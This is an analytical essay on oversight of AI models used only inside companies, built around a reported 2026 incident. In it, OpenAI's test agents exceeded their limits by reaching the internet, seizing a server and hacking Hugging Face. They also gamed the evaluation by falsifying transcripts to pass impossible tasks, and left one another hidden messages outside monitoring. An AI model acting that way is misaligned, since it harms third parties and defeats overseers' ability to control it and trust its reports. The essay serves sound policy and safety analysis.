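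Kwon and Casper examined how rules that governments adopted or proposed in 2025 deal with internal use. They covered the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found gaps in the rules' scope, their timing and the information regulators receive.

Rules often don't make clear whether they cover a model that stays inside the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A company could let several hundred engineers rely on a model for months and still call it testing. The federal bill would ban some deployments, but it defines deployment as giving access to outsiders, so the ban could never apply to a purely internal model. The EU's AI Act goes further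 and covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that a company connects to its own tools, although the boundaries are untested.

The rules also tend to assume that a model stays much the same between assessments. Staff may retrain an internal model every day and keep connecting it to new tools, and the company largely decides which changes require a new assessment. If it makes forty small changes in two months and judges each one minor, the model could become much more capable than the version the company assessed without anyone clearly breaking a rule. Developers must normally send California and New York a summary of internal risks every quarter, but the summary may describe a version the company has already replaced.

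Regulators also can't easily find out which internal models exist. Users, researchers and rivals soon notice the faults of a public product, but none of them can examine an internal one. Regulators may have the power to demand documents, but they have to know what to ask for. New York will make developers register, so the state will know who they are but not what they are running. California gets summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. In the EU, developers must submit the detailed Model Report only when they put a model on the market. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at the plants it oversees.

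Employees may therefore be the only people who can notice a dangerous internal model before it does harm. But Kwon and Casper caution that an employee has to recognise the problem, understand why it matters to a regulator, and accept a risk to their career. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Wider rules could also burden ordinary, harmless research.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

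The attack on Hugging Face began with internal models. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that an agent had reached the internet when it should not have. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff also found the messages but let the evaluation continue.

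In early July, responders took an internal server offline after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face.

Staff had seen several warning signs, but when the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the agents' messages meant. The people who had noticed the messages in May and June had evidently not made that clear to them.

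OpenAI's employees may have had too much to watch. Four people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that it often ran many evaluations at once, and so fast that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Employees may also have come to see escapes as normal. One told Time that models had broken out of test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes.

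Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence connecting its own models to the attack only on 20 July, after another alert. The FBI already knew of the attack by then, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In Dai's terms, the victim felt the effect but could not tell who had caused it. Only people at OpenAI could have told Hugging Face who was responsible, and they had not yet worked it out.

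Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they acted faster than any authority could have. They stopped the evaluations almost immediately, and by 25 July they had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner based on some early signs.

Existing reporting rules would probably not have warned officials in time. About two months passed between the agents' first messages and the attack, less than the usual interval between California's summaries. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype used by only a few staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype. An official who didn't know it existed could hardly have asked for its records in June.

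### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, was a technical contact for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could address seven agreed questions, such as what the agents had done and whether the agents had tried to conceal it. They could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised the company's systems, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

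METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own staff. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

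METR and Redwood concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and those agents were looking for ways to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. These falsifications were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scoring system rather than people.

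The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

The findings also depended on how much data OpenAI chose to share. The investigators had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits and received nearly 1,200, some of them duplicates, for the third. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and deserves credit for inviting them back, but a company that disliked the early findings could have stopped after two days.

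Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

METR also disclosed that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It said this worry had affected some decisions during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. An employee makes a similar compromise when they soften a memo to stay on good terms with a manager.

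### What California alleges

Officials acted last. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

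OpenAI objects to being singled out and says it has shared information and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California wants OpenAI to give up the profits from practices the state calls risky and return any money or property it gained through unfair competition. The state also wants court orders requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing METR used in six days. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter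 much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but four months after the attack the office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. The arrangement is meant to combine an insider's view with an outsider's freedom to publish. METR and Redwood tried it on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws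 in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same level of access as its employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, according to thezvi. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and said these agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

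Each agreement is narrow. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not tell the public what it learns about models that are only used internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

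Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which differ a good deal from ordinary employment:

| | An OpenAI safety researcher | Apollo's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually indefinite | Four months |
| Colleagues | Can approach most of them | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with others |
| Internal messages | Uses Slack, the company's messaging service | No access to Slack |
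| Models and data | Whatever the job requires | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for selected models and periods |
| Publication | Needs the company's permission | Two reports, subject to redaction |

OpenAI chooses the approved staff, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how that weakens its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

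The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored an alert for three days, and no log records the delay. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that the company had declined an attestation and that this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. Readers would know that something was missing, which is useful, but they could not tell whether it was trivial or serious.

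Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff help investigators find out what they have missed. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed also see the terms as a retreat. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step.

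OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because assessors often work with several companies and could carry secrets to a rival. But this risk is a better reason to limit what assessors can take away than what they can see. In the summer pilot, the researchers were accompanied and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI could let assessors read selected Slack channels under the same conditions.

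The blogger thezvi's most serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it is supposed to cover how test results affect release decisions. An assessor who doesn't examine those decisions might find a test excellent and never learn that executives ignored its results.

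It is harder to establish how Anthropic handles staff contact and redaction under its own pledge. Anthropic has been willing to accept outside scrutiny, which has already produced some uncomfortable findings. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful systems by itself.

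Assessors are closer to members of civil society with temporary access than to a new kind of employee. Their own organisations pay their salaries, so a developer cannot threaten their jobs as easily as it can an employee's. But OpenAI's assessors cannot stop a test, and the company can decline to invite them back. Under November's agreements, the company also decides much of what they see.

### When the groups need one another

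Officials depend on insiders for most of what they know about internal models. Even California's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Insiders need officials to impose consequences when developers ignore warnings. In the earlier inequality, insiders mainly raise the chance of detection and officials mainly raise the loss that follows, so neither group achieves much without the other.

Civil society can help insiders and officials interpret the information. The attorney general's lawyers could not easily have read 1,300 very long transcripts, but they can use METR's published findings to decide which records to request. Public accounts can also lead to new laws. The Indian Express reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, cited the attack when he argued that companies should have to report such incidents.

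But one group's work can also become an excuse for doing without another's. OpenAI responded to California's suit by pointing to what the Associated Press called "detailed technical and independent reports" on the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the adequacy of its safeguards, which is what the state is challenging. If legislators accept embedded assessors as a substitute for inspectors, developers will still control which questions anyone asks. Officials may also fail to build the expertise to ask their own, as happened when the aviation regulator relied on Boeing's delegated engineers.

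The threat of legal action can also make insiders less forthcoming. After the attack, OpenAI hired outside lawyers, who then hired experts. American courts often, though not always, let companies keep such work confidential. Staff who expect a lawsuit may put less in writing. A regulator can reduce this problem by lowering penalties for companies that promptly report their own incidents, as the Environmental Protection Agency does for pollution.

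Officials could also make better use of what assessors find. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got only a broad summary. A regulator may be able to demand the full version. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators do not know which documents to request. A published summary that marks its redactions gives them a good starting point.
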